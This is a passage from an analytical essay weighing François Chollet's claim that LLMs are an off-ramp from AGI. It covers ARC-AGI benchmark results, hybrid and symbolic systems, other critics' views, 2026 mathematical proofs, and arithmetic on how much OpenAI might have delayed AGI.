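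The Standard score is more useful for choosing between two models on equal terms, but the adapter score seems more relevant to Chollet's off-ramp claim. He doubted what anyone could build on LLMs, and the adapter uses only features that any developer can buy. The human players in the baseline could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The choice of harness still changes which company is ahead. Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap of the three, with 97.5% on the adapter and 49.8% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 97.72% without naming the harness. This is probably an adapter score, since the figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

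### Have the labs built Chollet's hybrid?

Chollet proposed combining a neural network's intuition with an exact search for programs. Some systems that do well on ARC-AGI-3 explicitly do something like this. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which an LLM writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against everything that has happened so far. The LLM revises the program when a prediction fails, and the system uses the program to plan its moves once it seems right.

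With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% with the official harness. A combination of two Claude models scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues did not change any model's parameters, but they used a stronger model or more reasoning to rerun the games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the totals somewhat. Chollet would also exclude a purpose-built harness like Schema from the official scores. Still, the results show how much an LLM can gain from writing down a hypothesis in a form that a computer can check.

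Astra did something similar without a harness designed for the purpose. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. In one game its notes included "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which recorded the level and the direction a central hub was facing, followed by the lengths of the moving parts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, reproduced the example in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and considered the result a vindication.

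Astra and Schema look like the hybrid of program search and neural networks that Chollet wanted, but with the roles reversed. In his design, program search controlled the overall process and used neural networks for suggestions, whereas in these systems an LLM controls the process and writes rules or programs as needed. Nobody had to supply a hand-made list of a hundred basic operations, because the LLM could already program.

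That makes it difficult to call the LLM a detour. The Standard scores suggest that success depended on the quality of the LLM as well as the harness. The best result on the Standard harness rose from 0.51% in March to 81.2% in November, mostly because the models improved. An LLM that keeps misunderstanding the game will write the wrong program however good its tools are.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. Its agents try short sequences of actions and save what they find in files, including confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. All the learning happens in the text that the LLM reads and writes, while its parameters stay fixed. This makes it hard for Chollet to object to such models on the grounds that a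 frozen LLM learns nothing on the fly, as he had argued.

One could count the files as part of the system and say that it is no longer an LLM. Chollet would then be right that an LLM alone is not enough, but Patel's friends in the field, who already expected to add reasoning, would be right too. If LLMs can lead to AGI once labs add reasoning, notes and a way to run code, then the labs were never far from the right approach.

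The labs publish too little about training for outsiders to tell whether the best models carry out something like program search in their internal calculations or have learned a great many strategies that happen to suit small puzzle games. Chollet's case would look stronger if the frontier labs had built explicit program search into their models, as he suggested when he launched Ndea, but there is no public evidence that Astra works that way.

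### Small and symbolic systems

Several systems that don't use LLMs have been tried on ARC, the test Chollet designed to favour new ideas. Some are remarkably cheap to run, but none scores close to the best LLM-based entries. If LLMs were drawing effort away from a better approach, these systems might be expected to show it.

Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2 shows what an LLM can do within the contest's limits. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed heavily to fit on the four GPUs. Several agents work on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that might transform the grids. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributed to many small improvements, none of them decisive.

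AlexNot, a system with no neural network, is at the other extreme. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it looks for the program that describes a puzzle's examples most briefly. It starts with candidate programs, changes them at random and keeps the better ones, while hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising changes. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each.

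The table compares some of these systems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the contest's budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each, which serves as an upper limit where no exact cost is available.

| System | How it works | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frieder's agents | Large LLM that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Up to $0.42 |
| Model with 76 million parameters | Neural network trained from scratch | 35.69% | Up to $0.42 |
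| *ARCANA* | Program synthesis with 48 million parameters | 32.5% | Up to $0.42 |
| NVIDIA's 2025 winner | Small language model with test-time training | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot | Program search without a neural network | 13.33% | $0.000035 |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little, but the differences between the two ends of the table are large. AlexNot gets more than half the score of NVIDIA's winner at about 1/5,700 of the cost per puzzle. Frieder's system gets more than six times AlexNot's score, at up to 12,000 times the cost. A developer who needs correct answers would choose Frieder's system, since even 42 cents per puzzle is not much to pay.

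The small systems look better if the aim is to learn from little data. The Tiny Recursive Model has only about 7 million parameters and improves its answer by running the same network repeatedly. It scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. CompressARC trains on one puzzle at a time, with no other data, and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card.

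Chollet's formula would rate such systems more favourably than a ranking by score does, because they start with few priors and are given about a thousand puzzles at most, whereas an LLM has processed a large part of the internet. But most of that text doesn't help with coloured grids, so it barely counts in the formula, and the formula doesn't settle which kind of system is more intelligent.

All of the small systems with scores on both tests do much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's transformer, for example, falls from 44% to 7%. If these methods learned in a more general way, their scores should have fallen less. LLM scores showed a similar drop in early 2025 but recovered within about a year.

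Symbolic and neural methods also seem to solve somewhat different puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVIDIA's winning system and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either had scored alone. *ARCANA* (2026) combines a program-writing network with test-time training, and it scored 7.5 points lower without that training. Both results support Chollet's preference for hybrids. Case and Danger say the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI.

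The comparison isn't entirely fair to the alternatives. Two people wrote AlexNot and Vakde works alone, while Frieder started from a model that Alibaba had paid to train. The small systems' low scores may partly reflect the imbalance of money and talent that Chollet complained about. Nobody knows how such systems would do after ten years of investment on the scale that LLMs have received. Still, with close to $1 million in prizes awarded in 2026, contestants had strong reasons to try anything that might win, and an LLM-based method passed the 85% mark.

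### Chollet's conditions in hindsight

In 2024 Chollet said that AI might be on track for AGI if a model scored 80% on ARC within a year, provided nobody had trained it to anticipate the test. o3 met the score requirement in six months, though only with the larger amount of computing power, which Chollet had not ruled out.

The training is harder to judge because OpenAI used the public puzzles and has not published everything else it used. It may have given o3 many similar problems, which Chollet would have counted as cheating. But his reaction matters more than the exact terms. He had asked for evidence that a model could adapt to a new task, and he said o3 had provided it.

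He also wanted "a critical mass of cases". Since then, leading models have passed two further versions of his test, both released after reasoning models appeared. ARC Prize (2026) says that nobody can memorise the games in ARC-AGI-3 because some remain hidden. Developers could still have made thousands of imitation games after March 2026, and scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in five months, which is fast enough to raise the question of whether they did.

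Some of the other scores fit that suspicion. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Anthropic may have trained its model on games, or on long tasks of every kind, and the harness may also have differed. Training on long tasks in general would be the more interesting explanation, because the skill would have transferred to games.

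Training data can't fully explain some of the models' results in mathematics. Faisal reported that the ARC Prize team had pointed to two such results in its account of the year: OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The models can't have memorised these proofs, because nobody had found them before. They may have assembled the proofs from familiar techniques, but Chollet had said that LLMs could not combine familiar pieces in new ways.

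Together, these results meet the spirit of his conditions, if not every detail. They don't show that the systems are AGI, and Chollet had never said they would. TNW quoted ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI" after Astra's result.

### New versions of the test

A sceptic of ARC might say that Chollet replaces the test whenever an LLM passes it. ARC-AGI-2 followed o3 by three months, and Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should appear in the first quarter of 2027. If there were always another test for LLMs to fail, no score could count against the off-ramp claim.

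The record doesn't fully support this complaint. ARC Prize has never said that passing ARC-AGI-1 or 2 would prove a system was AGI, and it describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. Each new version also exposed a real weakness in the models of the time. People with no training could solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games, while the best models could solve almost none of them.

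What has changed is how long the gaps last.

| Version | Released | Leading models at first | First LLM-based score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | A few percent | June 2026 or earlier | At most 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% | September 2026 | 5 months |

The table uses scores on unpublished puzzles and games, with the Provider Adapter for ARC-AGI-3. The first row exaggerates the trend a little, since hardly anyone at the big labs was trying to solve ARC in its early years. Even so, if LLMs were a dead end, their weaknesses should persist. The labs fixed each new weakness in much less time than the last by improving LLMs and the software around them.

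ARC-AGI-4 could be a better test of what remains. The foundation says it will test invention with tasks that require a new idea. In earlier versions, a system had to find a rule that the puzzle's designer had already thought of. Systems had a similar advantage with the mathematical proofs, because someone had stated the problem precisely and a computer could check each step. Coming up with a useful idea when nobody has defined the problem may be much harder.

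It could also be harder to test fairly. The earlier versions were persuasive because ordinary people found them easy, so a machine that failed was missing something most people have. Few people invent anything very new in the few minutes a puzzle allows. If most human testers also fail ARC-AGI-4, a low score for an LLM would be weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence. If they pass and the best models score close to zero again, Chollet will have found another real gap between people and models, and the first thing to watch will be how many months models take to close it.

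## What Chollet and other critics of language models say now

Chollet still thinks LLMs are a poor way to build AI, but he no longer talks as though they lead away from AGI. In March 2026 he expected AGI in about 2030, partly because of the money going into LLMs, and in September he moved his forecast earlier. Other well-known critics have different objections. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are strong evidence against some of these objections, while its weaker results on ordinary research work support others.

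### Chollet's forecasts since 2024

The o3 result of December 2024 persuaded Chollet that a model could adapt to new tasks. He didn't consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, searches through moves. If so, o3 was a kind of program search that used plain-language reasoning in place of programs. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, described it more simply as an LLM with more reinforcement learning than o1. If McAleese was right, OpenAI had added reasoning in roughly the way Patel's friends expected.

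A few weeks later Chollet played down the test. In a post that Willison copied to his blog, he called ARC-AGI-1 "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". By fluid intelligence he meant the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He wrote that a system that failed the test could hardly adapt at all, and that one that passed had shown only that it could adapt to some degree. In 2024, before an LLM-based system had passed the test, he had told Patel that solving it would be a huge milestone. The later post doesn't contradict that, but the emphasis had changed.

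In 2025 Chollet cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five, though he was no more impressed by the size of models than before. In a talk that year, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that making models bigger had reached its limits as a way to achieve intelligence. He said the field's focus on size had blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, in which it learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". His optimism about AGI therefore came from what labs were adding to LLMs after pretraining.

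In March 2026, on a podcast by Ndea's backer Y Combinator, Chollet predicted that AGI could arrive as early as 2030, about the same date as his 2025 forecast of five years. He thought ARC Prize would by then have reached the sixth or seventh version of its test. He based the forecast partly on the scale of investment in LLMs and in side bets on other approaches.

That reasoning is hard to square with calling LLMs an off-ramp, because money spent on an off-ramp should not bring AGI closer. On the same podcast, he said that scaling up deep learning was producing real progress but was probably not the best method. This is a much milder criticism, because an inefficient method can still lead to AGI.

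According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, the best models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched that month, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported his view that models did well only when people built elaborate software scaffolding around them, and that the intelligence lay in the scaffolding.

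Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with nothing more elaborate than a way to keep its own notes. Chollet said progress had been about twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which gave no new date. Knoop was more guarded, writing in a remark TNW quoted, "We lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

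Chollet does not seem to have repeated or withdrawn his remark about OpenAI since Afifi-Sabet reprinted it in October. According to ARC Prize (2026), the ARC-AGI-3 launch event featured a public conversation between him and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

Chollet still objects to the concentration on LLMs. On the March podcast he suggested that other methods could produce comparable breakthroughs if they received the same resources as LLMs. One of his examples was genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a set of candidate solutions and keep the best ones. Nobody has tested this at close to the necessary scale. Even if he is right, this is a weaker claim than that OpenAI caused a delay of five to ten years, because comparable breakthroughs would have taken the field about as far as LLMs have.

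### Why he thinks coding agents succeed

LLM-based agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, which looks like strong evidence against Chollet. He answered on the podcast that programming suits LLMs unusually well because a computer can check the result.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program that comes with automated tests. It edits the code and runs the tests. If they pass, training makes that sequence of steps more likely in future, much as DeepSeek's method did with mathematics problems. No person has to write or mark an answer, so the developer can generate as much practice as it can afford. The agent also learns to predict what code will do when it runs, which helps it plan. For an essay or a business strategy, the developer has to rely on human opinions, which are slow to collect and often conflict.

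Chollet concludes that coding agents can become far more useful without any increase in fluid intelligence. He gave a similar explanation for the high scores on ARC-AGI-2, where a system can check a proposed rule against the example grids. This follows from his definition of intelligence, under which millions of practice attempts count as experience and lower a system's intelligence score.

The explanation also makes a testable prediction that AI will improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the work and slowly at others. But it has little bearing on whether LLMs can reach AGI by OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. If developers find ways to check most of that work automatically, they may not need a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

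### What Ndea is building

Ndea is trying to replace the method by which machines learn, which is a more ambitious project than adding program search to an LLM. Chollet wants its systems to find the shortest set of exact rules that explains the data, where a neural network would fit a curve with billions of parameters. He relies on the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description:

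> total length = length of the rules + length of whatever the rules fail to predict

Suppose a sensor has taken 1,000 readings of 10 bits each, so storing them all takes 10,000 bits. A simple rule that takes 200 bits to write down predicts all but 20 of them. Each exception takes 20 bits to record, 10 for its position and 10 for its value, so the total is 200 + 400 = 600 bits. A more complicated rule predicts every reading but takes 700 bits to write down. The principle favours the simple rule and treats the 20 exceptions as noise, which the complicated rule probably overfits.

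Finding such rules is the difficult part, because gradient descent doesn't work on them. Ndea proposes using "symbolic descent" instead, which Chollet describes as the equivalent of gradient descent for symbolic models. The name describes the method's goal more than how it works. Ndea also plans to build a library of useful abstractions. Each time the system solves a problem, it can save any new ones it has found and reuse them later, as The Decoder explained.

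If this works, Ndea's systems should need much less data than LLMs, cost less to run and adapt better to change. Chollet thinks the core of an AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code, drawing on a large store of knowledge. One reason to doubt the approach is that his own 2019 paper included a case in which the shortest rule gave the wrong answer on new data. Another is that program search without an LLM has so far scored poorly on his puzzles.

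Chollet put Ndea's chance of success at around 10% to 15%. If he thinks AGI is at least 50% likely by the early 2030s, Ndea could account for at most 15 of those 50 percentage points, even assuming its success would bring AGI by then. The other 35 would have to come from LLMs, systems built around them or someone else's alternative approach. He didn't break down his forecast this way, but he can hardly be counting on his own lab to produce AGI by the early 2030s.

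### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun used the off-ramp metaphor before Chollet did. In February 2023, sixteen months before Chollet's podcast appearance, LeCun wrote on Twitter that LLMs were "an off-ramp" on the highway towards human-level AI. He was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta released its own LLaMA models that same month, so he was disagreeing with much of his employer's strategy.

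His main objection is that text contains too little of what people know about the world. He compares the data an LLM receives with what a four-year-old has seen:

> child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes
>
> LLM: 30 trillion word fragments × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

By age four, a child has therefore taken in about as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun thinks children learn from this visual data that unsupported objects fall and that things still exist when nobody can see them. But children blind from birth also learn these things, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

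Yann LeCun proposes training systems to predict what will happen in a video without predicting every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and training a model to do so wastes effort. His design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, turns each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. In June 2025 his group at Meta reported on V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind trained on more than a million hours of video. After training on only 62 hours of robot data, it could control a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place new objects. This is good evidence that the method works for simple physical tasks, though it doesn't show that AGI requires it.

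LeCun also argued in 2023 that LLMs must become unreliable over long answers. If each word fragment has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n fragments stays correct with this probability:

> P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each fragment has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 fragments has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 fragments has almost no chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can never notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning models routinely notice mistakes and go back to fix them, and they now produce proofs far longer than 1,000 fragments.

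### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, criticizes LLMs, though their supporters often quote him. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods which benefit from more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people saw LLMs as the perfect example, but Sutton objects that they also rely on human knowledge, in the form of human writing. He told Patel in September 2025 that an LLM learns what a person would say, while an intelligent agent needs a goal and has to find out from the world whether its actions achieved it.

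Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning throughout their lives. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximation of it. For the same reason, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Chollet also argues that no store of knowledge can keep up with a changing world, but his solution is a system that can find a rule from a few examples.

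Ordinary neural networks are bad at this. Learning something new can overwrite what they already know, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They can also gradually lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units to random values.

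Sutton now says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That claim goes further than the 2024 experiments, which mainly tested a network's ability to learn new tasks, and Oak Lab has not yet shown that the ideas work in a large model. It is aiming for a trillion parameters on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Sutton is less hostile to LLMs than he may seem. He told Sequoia that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The agents that solved ARC-AGI-3 went some way towards learning from experience, since they tried actions and recorded the results. But their parameters stayed fixed, and Sutton would probably not call that learning. The practical difference would appear over months, because an assistant that relies on notes has to find and reread the right ones, while a person gets better at a job by practising it.

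### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need to work with symbols, and one of his early experiments shows why. He trained a network to copy binary numbers but used only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, which ends in 1, it got the last digit wrong, because it had learned about each digit separately and none of its training examples had a 1 in the last place. A person sees that the output is the same as the input and can apply that rule to any number.

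Astra's compact notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look much more like the person's rule. ARC Prize called them the "most precise symbolic model" of new environments it had seen. In his September 2026 post, Marcus welcomed this but said the key question was how robust the ability was, which nobody knew. He expected Astra to struggle often with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer could verify the answer. He also challenged claims by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about Astra being AGI, and complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the model worked.

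Marcus may well have been right that AI needs symbols. But an LLM-based system made these symbolic models itself, without engineers supplying the rules of the game. If that ability proves robust, it would vindicate his view that intelligence requires symbols but weaken the case that LLMs cannot provide them.

### Schulman and chat models

John Schulman, who helped create ChatGPT and left OpenAI in 2024, publicly asked in October 2026 why AGI still seemed so far off when chat models were already superhuman. daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to* paraphrased his answer as being that conversational ability and general intelligence are different things. The article took his remarks to imply that ChatGPT might have been a detour, which sounds much like Chollet's complaint, but it did not quote him saying so.

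Schulman's point concerns one way of training LLMs. To make a chat model, developers collect people's ratings of its replies and train it to produce replies that people prefer. This teaches the model to be clear and agreeable, but raters may not notice when a pleasant reply is wrong. Agents and reasoning models are also LLMs, but they learn mostly from whether they completed a task. Someone could therefore agree with Schulman completely and still expect LLMs to lead to AGI.

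If Chollet is right, some of the work on chat did not bring AGI closer. But chat also brought in the customers and investors who paid for the later work on reasoning.

### A survey from March 2025

News articles often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as proof that most experts agree with the critics. Voss cited it alongside Chollet's remark in October 2026. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 76% rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

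Respondents could interpret the wording in different ways. Someone who took the current approach to mean training ever-larger models on more text could answer "very unlikely" and still expect LLMs with reasoning and tools to succeed. Chollet's position in 2025 was close to that. Another respondent might have counted reasoning models as a current approach and doubted those as well. The survey didn't ask whether LLMs would be part of an eventual AGI, or whether work on them had delayed it.

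The survey is also old. The AAAI published the results shortly before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which LLM-based systems have since nearly solved. The results are reasonable evidence that many researchers doubted in early 2025 that scale alone would be enough. They don't show whether the respondents have since changed their minds, so they are poor evidence of expert opinion in December 2026.

### Proofs and research work in 2026

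The year's mathematical results are the best evidence against the claim that LLMs only retrieve stored information. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

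The models did build on known techniques. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the proof. But human mathematicians build on earlier work too. The proofs also refute LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate until a long answer fails.

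They fit Chollet's newer argument about checkable rewards much better. A computer can check whether a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is correct, so a model can try repeatedly without the risk of a wrong proof being accepted. That can take many attempts. Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and no other model solved any. Pixel Magazine reported that single attempts cost up to $300 and that extra runs, which didn't count towards the score, cost well over $220,000 in total. On the hardest tier of the main FrontierMath test, where the answers are already known, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra.

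Models are doing less well on work that can't be checked automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data center.

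The models failed in ways Chollet and Marcus would expect. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model that misjudges its own output can't improve much by checking it, and the work in these tasks couldn't be checked automatically. The gap between two models with similar benchmark scores supports Marcus's warning that high scores may not carry over to open-ended work.

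Epoch's study covers only one organisation's tasks, and its staff set the standard. An average of 82% is also higher than one would expect if the field had chosen the wrong approach years ago. The results show that the best models still fall short of a competent employee, but they don't show whether this is because LLMs can never learn something the work requires or because such work is hard to grade during training.

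The proofs and Epoch's tests provide little evidence about LeCun's and Sutton's main objections. A model can prove a theorem without being able to predict what happens to a cup knocked off a table, and Epoch did not test whether a model improved at a job over several months. Evidence on those points would have to come from robots working in unfamiliar homes, or from agents that stay in one job long enough to learn it.

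## Could OpenAI have cost the field five to ten years?

A five-year delay is hard to reconcile with Chollet's own forecasts, and a ten-year delay is nearly impossible to reconcile with them. His estimate also assumes that no other company would have started the rush into LLMs, but Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before ChatGPT came out. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI brought AGI closer, but nobody can reliably estimate by how much either.

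### The dates the figure implies

As a formula, the delay Chollet described is:

> delay = date AGI arrives − date it would have arrived had OpenAI acted differently

In 2024, Chollet expected AGI in about ten years. By 2026, he expected it in the early 2030s, perhaps as soon as 2030. If his claim about OpenAI is right, subtracting five to ten years from each forecast gives the range of dates when AGI would have arrived without the setback.

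| AGI arrives | Arrival without a 5-year delay | Arrival without a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 (his forecast in 2024) | 2029 | 2024 |
| 2033 | 2028 | 2023 |
| 2030 | 2025 | 2020 |

Most of the ten-year column is impossible or nearly so. If AGI arrives in 2030, a ten-year delay means it would otherwise have arrived in 2020, when by Chollet's account the labs still shared everything. OpenAI's actions in 2022 and 2023 can't have delayed something due in 2020. Even under his 2024 forecast, AGI would otherwise have arrived in the year he was speaking.

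The five-year column implies a smaller difference in speed. Suppose the harm began at the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. If AGI arrives in 2034, the field will have taken eleven years from that point. Without OpenAI it would have taken six, moving about 1.8 times as fast. If AGI arrives in 2030, the field will have taken seven years. Without OpenAI it would have taken two, moving 3.5 times as fast.

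Chollet's estimate is easier to defend if the delay began with GPT-3 in 2020. If AGI then arrived in 2034, a ten-year delay would mean that the field could have reached it in four years instead of fourteen. But Google didn't restrict its publications until 2023, and papers on language models multiplied only after ChatGPT, so most of the harm he described can't have begun that early.

His dates also depend on a breakthrough nobody had made, a way to add the deliberate reasoning that he told Patel was the hard part. Knoop said on the same podcast that he expected ARC to take years to solve, even with a million dollars on offer. If adding this reasoning was that hard, it is difficult to believe that researchers would have found a way, developed it and reached AGI by 2025, even if OpenAI had behaved better.

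The transformer's history gives a rough idea of how long development might take after a breakthrough. Five and a half years passed between Google's paper and ChatGPT. At that pace, AGI in 2025 would have required a breakthrough in program search by about the middle of 2019, before Chollet had published ARC. AGI in 2029 would have required one by about the middle of 2023, which is at least possible. AGI might need less development than a chatbot did if a system that learns efficiently could help improve itself, but Chollet did not argue this.

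The five-to-ten-year figure also no longer fits Chollet's own forecast. His 2024 forecast implied that AGI would have arrived between 2024 and 2029 without OpenAI. If those dates still hold and AGI arrives in 2030, as he now expects, the delay is one to six years. Chollet could reply that the dates without OpenAI should move earlier too. But he brought his forecast forward largely because LLM-based systems had improved and investment in the field had grown, and neither is much reason to think that AGI would have come sooner without OpenAI.

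### Google before ChatGPT

Even a real delay from LLMs would not all be OpenAI's doing, because Google had already built chatbots that it did not release.

Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, said in August 2026 that Google had a ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI did. He said Google didn't release it because it wasn't always accurate by the standards of a search engine and had some safety problems (Hindustan Times, *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because*, 2026).

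Thibault Sottiaux, who worked at DeepMind for six years and now leads engineering on OpenAI's Codex, gave a less flattering reason the same week. According to IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), he wrote on X that DeepMind had built a similar product, LMChat, a year before ChatGPT. He said Google shelved it for fear that it would compete with Google Search, and did not let DeepMind release anything that might disrupt the existing business. Sottiaux works for a competitor, and Dean had a reason to make Google look careful, but they agree that Google could have released a chatbot and chose not to.

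Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had also trained a chatbot, the first version of Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. At least three companies therefore had a working chatbot by the time ChatGPT came out.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described the same period in several interviews. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that researchers had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract concepts. Transformers with some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough, and DeepMind and other leading labs were already experimenting with them. In the transcript published by Versolexis, he credits OpenAI with scaling up the technology and releasing it to the public, and says that nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how popular it would be. He explained that people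 who build a system see its flaws every day and can miss how useful others will find it.

Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, which it could hardly have done from scratch. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes how Google reoriented itself around the AI boom. DeepMind, which for years had faced no pressure to contribute to Google's profits, became central to the company's main products.

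This testimony supports part of what Chollet said. OpenAI did change what Google's researchers worked on, and it ended DeepMind's freedom to pursue science without worrying about revenue. Hassabis regrets this. "I'd rather it would have stayed more of a scientific level," he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024). But he didn't say the change had slowed progress towards AGI.

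Without ChatGPT, Google would probably have kept building larger LLMs, as it had with PaLM. When it would have released a chatbot is less clear. Fear for its search business might have held it back for years, but it could not have stopped Anthropic, Meta or the many start-ups that could read its papers from releasing their own. Once one of them succeeded, Google would have had to decide whether to compete, as it did in December 2022. A delay of one to three years therefore seems more likely than one of five or ten.

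### How much an early start could cost

If OpenAI only brought the rush forward, its share of any delay depends on how many years early the rush began and how badly the rush slowed useful work. Suppose that AGI needs an approach other than LLMs, and that the rush continues until AGI arrives. Then:

> delay due to OpenAI = years the rush came early × (normal speed ÷ speed during the rush − 1)

Suppose the rush came two years early and halved the speed of work on the right approach. Work that would have taken the field two years at full speed would then take four, so AGI would arrive two years late.

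A five-year delay would require those two years of work to take seven, which means the rush would have cut the speed of research by 71%. A ten-year delay would require them to take twelve, a cut of 83%. Cuts that deep are hard to reconcile with the growth since 2022 in papers on subjects other than language models. But few of those papers concern rival routes to AGI, so Chollet could argue that research on those routes fared much worse than average.

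Chollet could also argue that, without OpenAI, no other company would have released a successful chatbot for five years. Halving the speed of progress would then be enough for a five-year delay. That would require Google, Anthropic and every other company to have held back a popular product until late 2027.

### The case that OpenAI brought AGI closer

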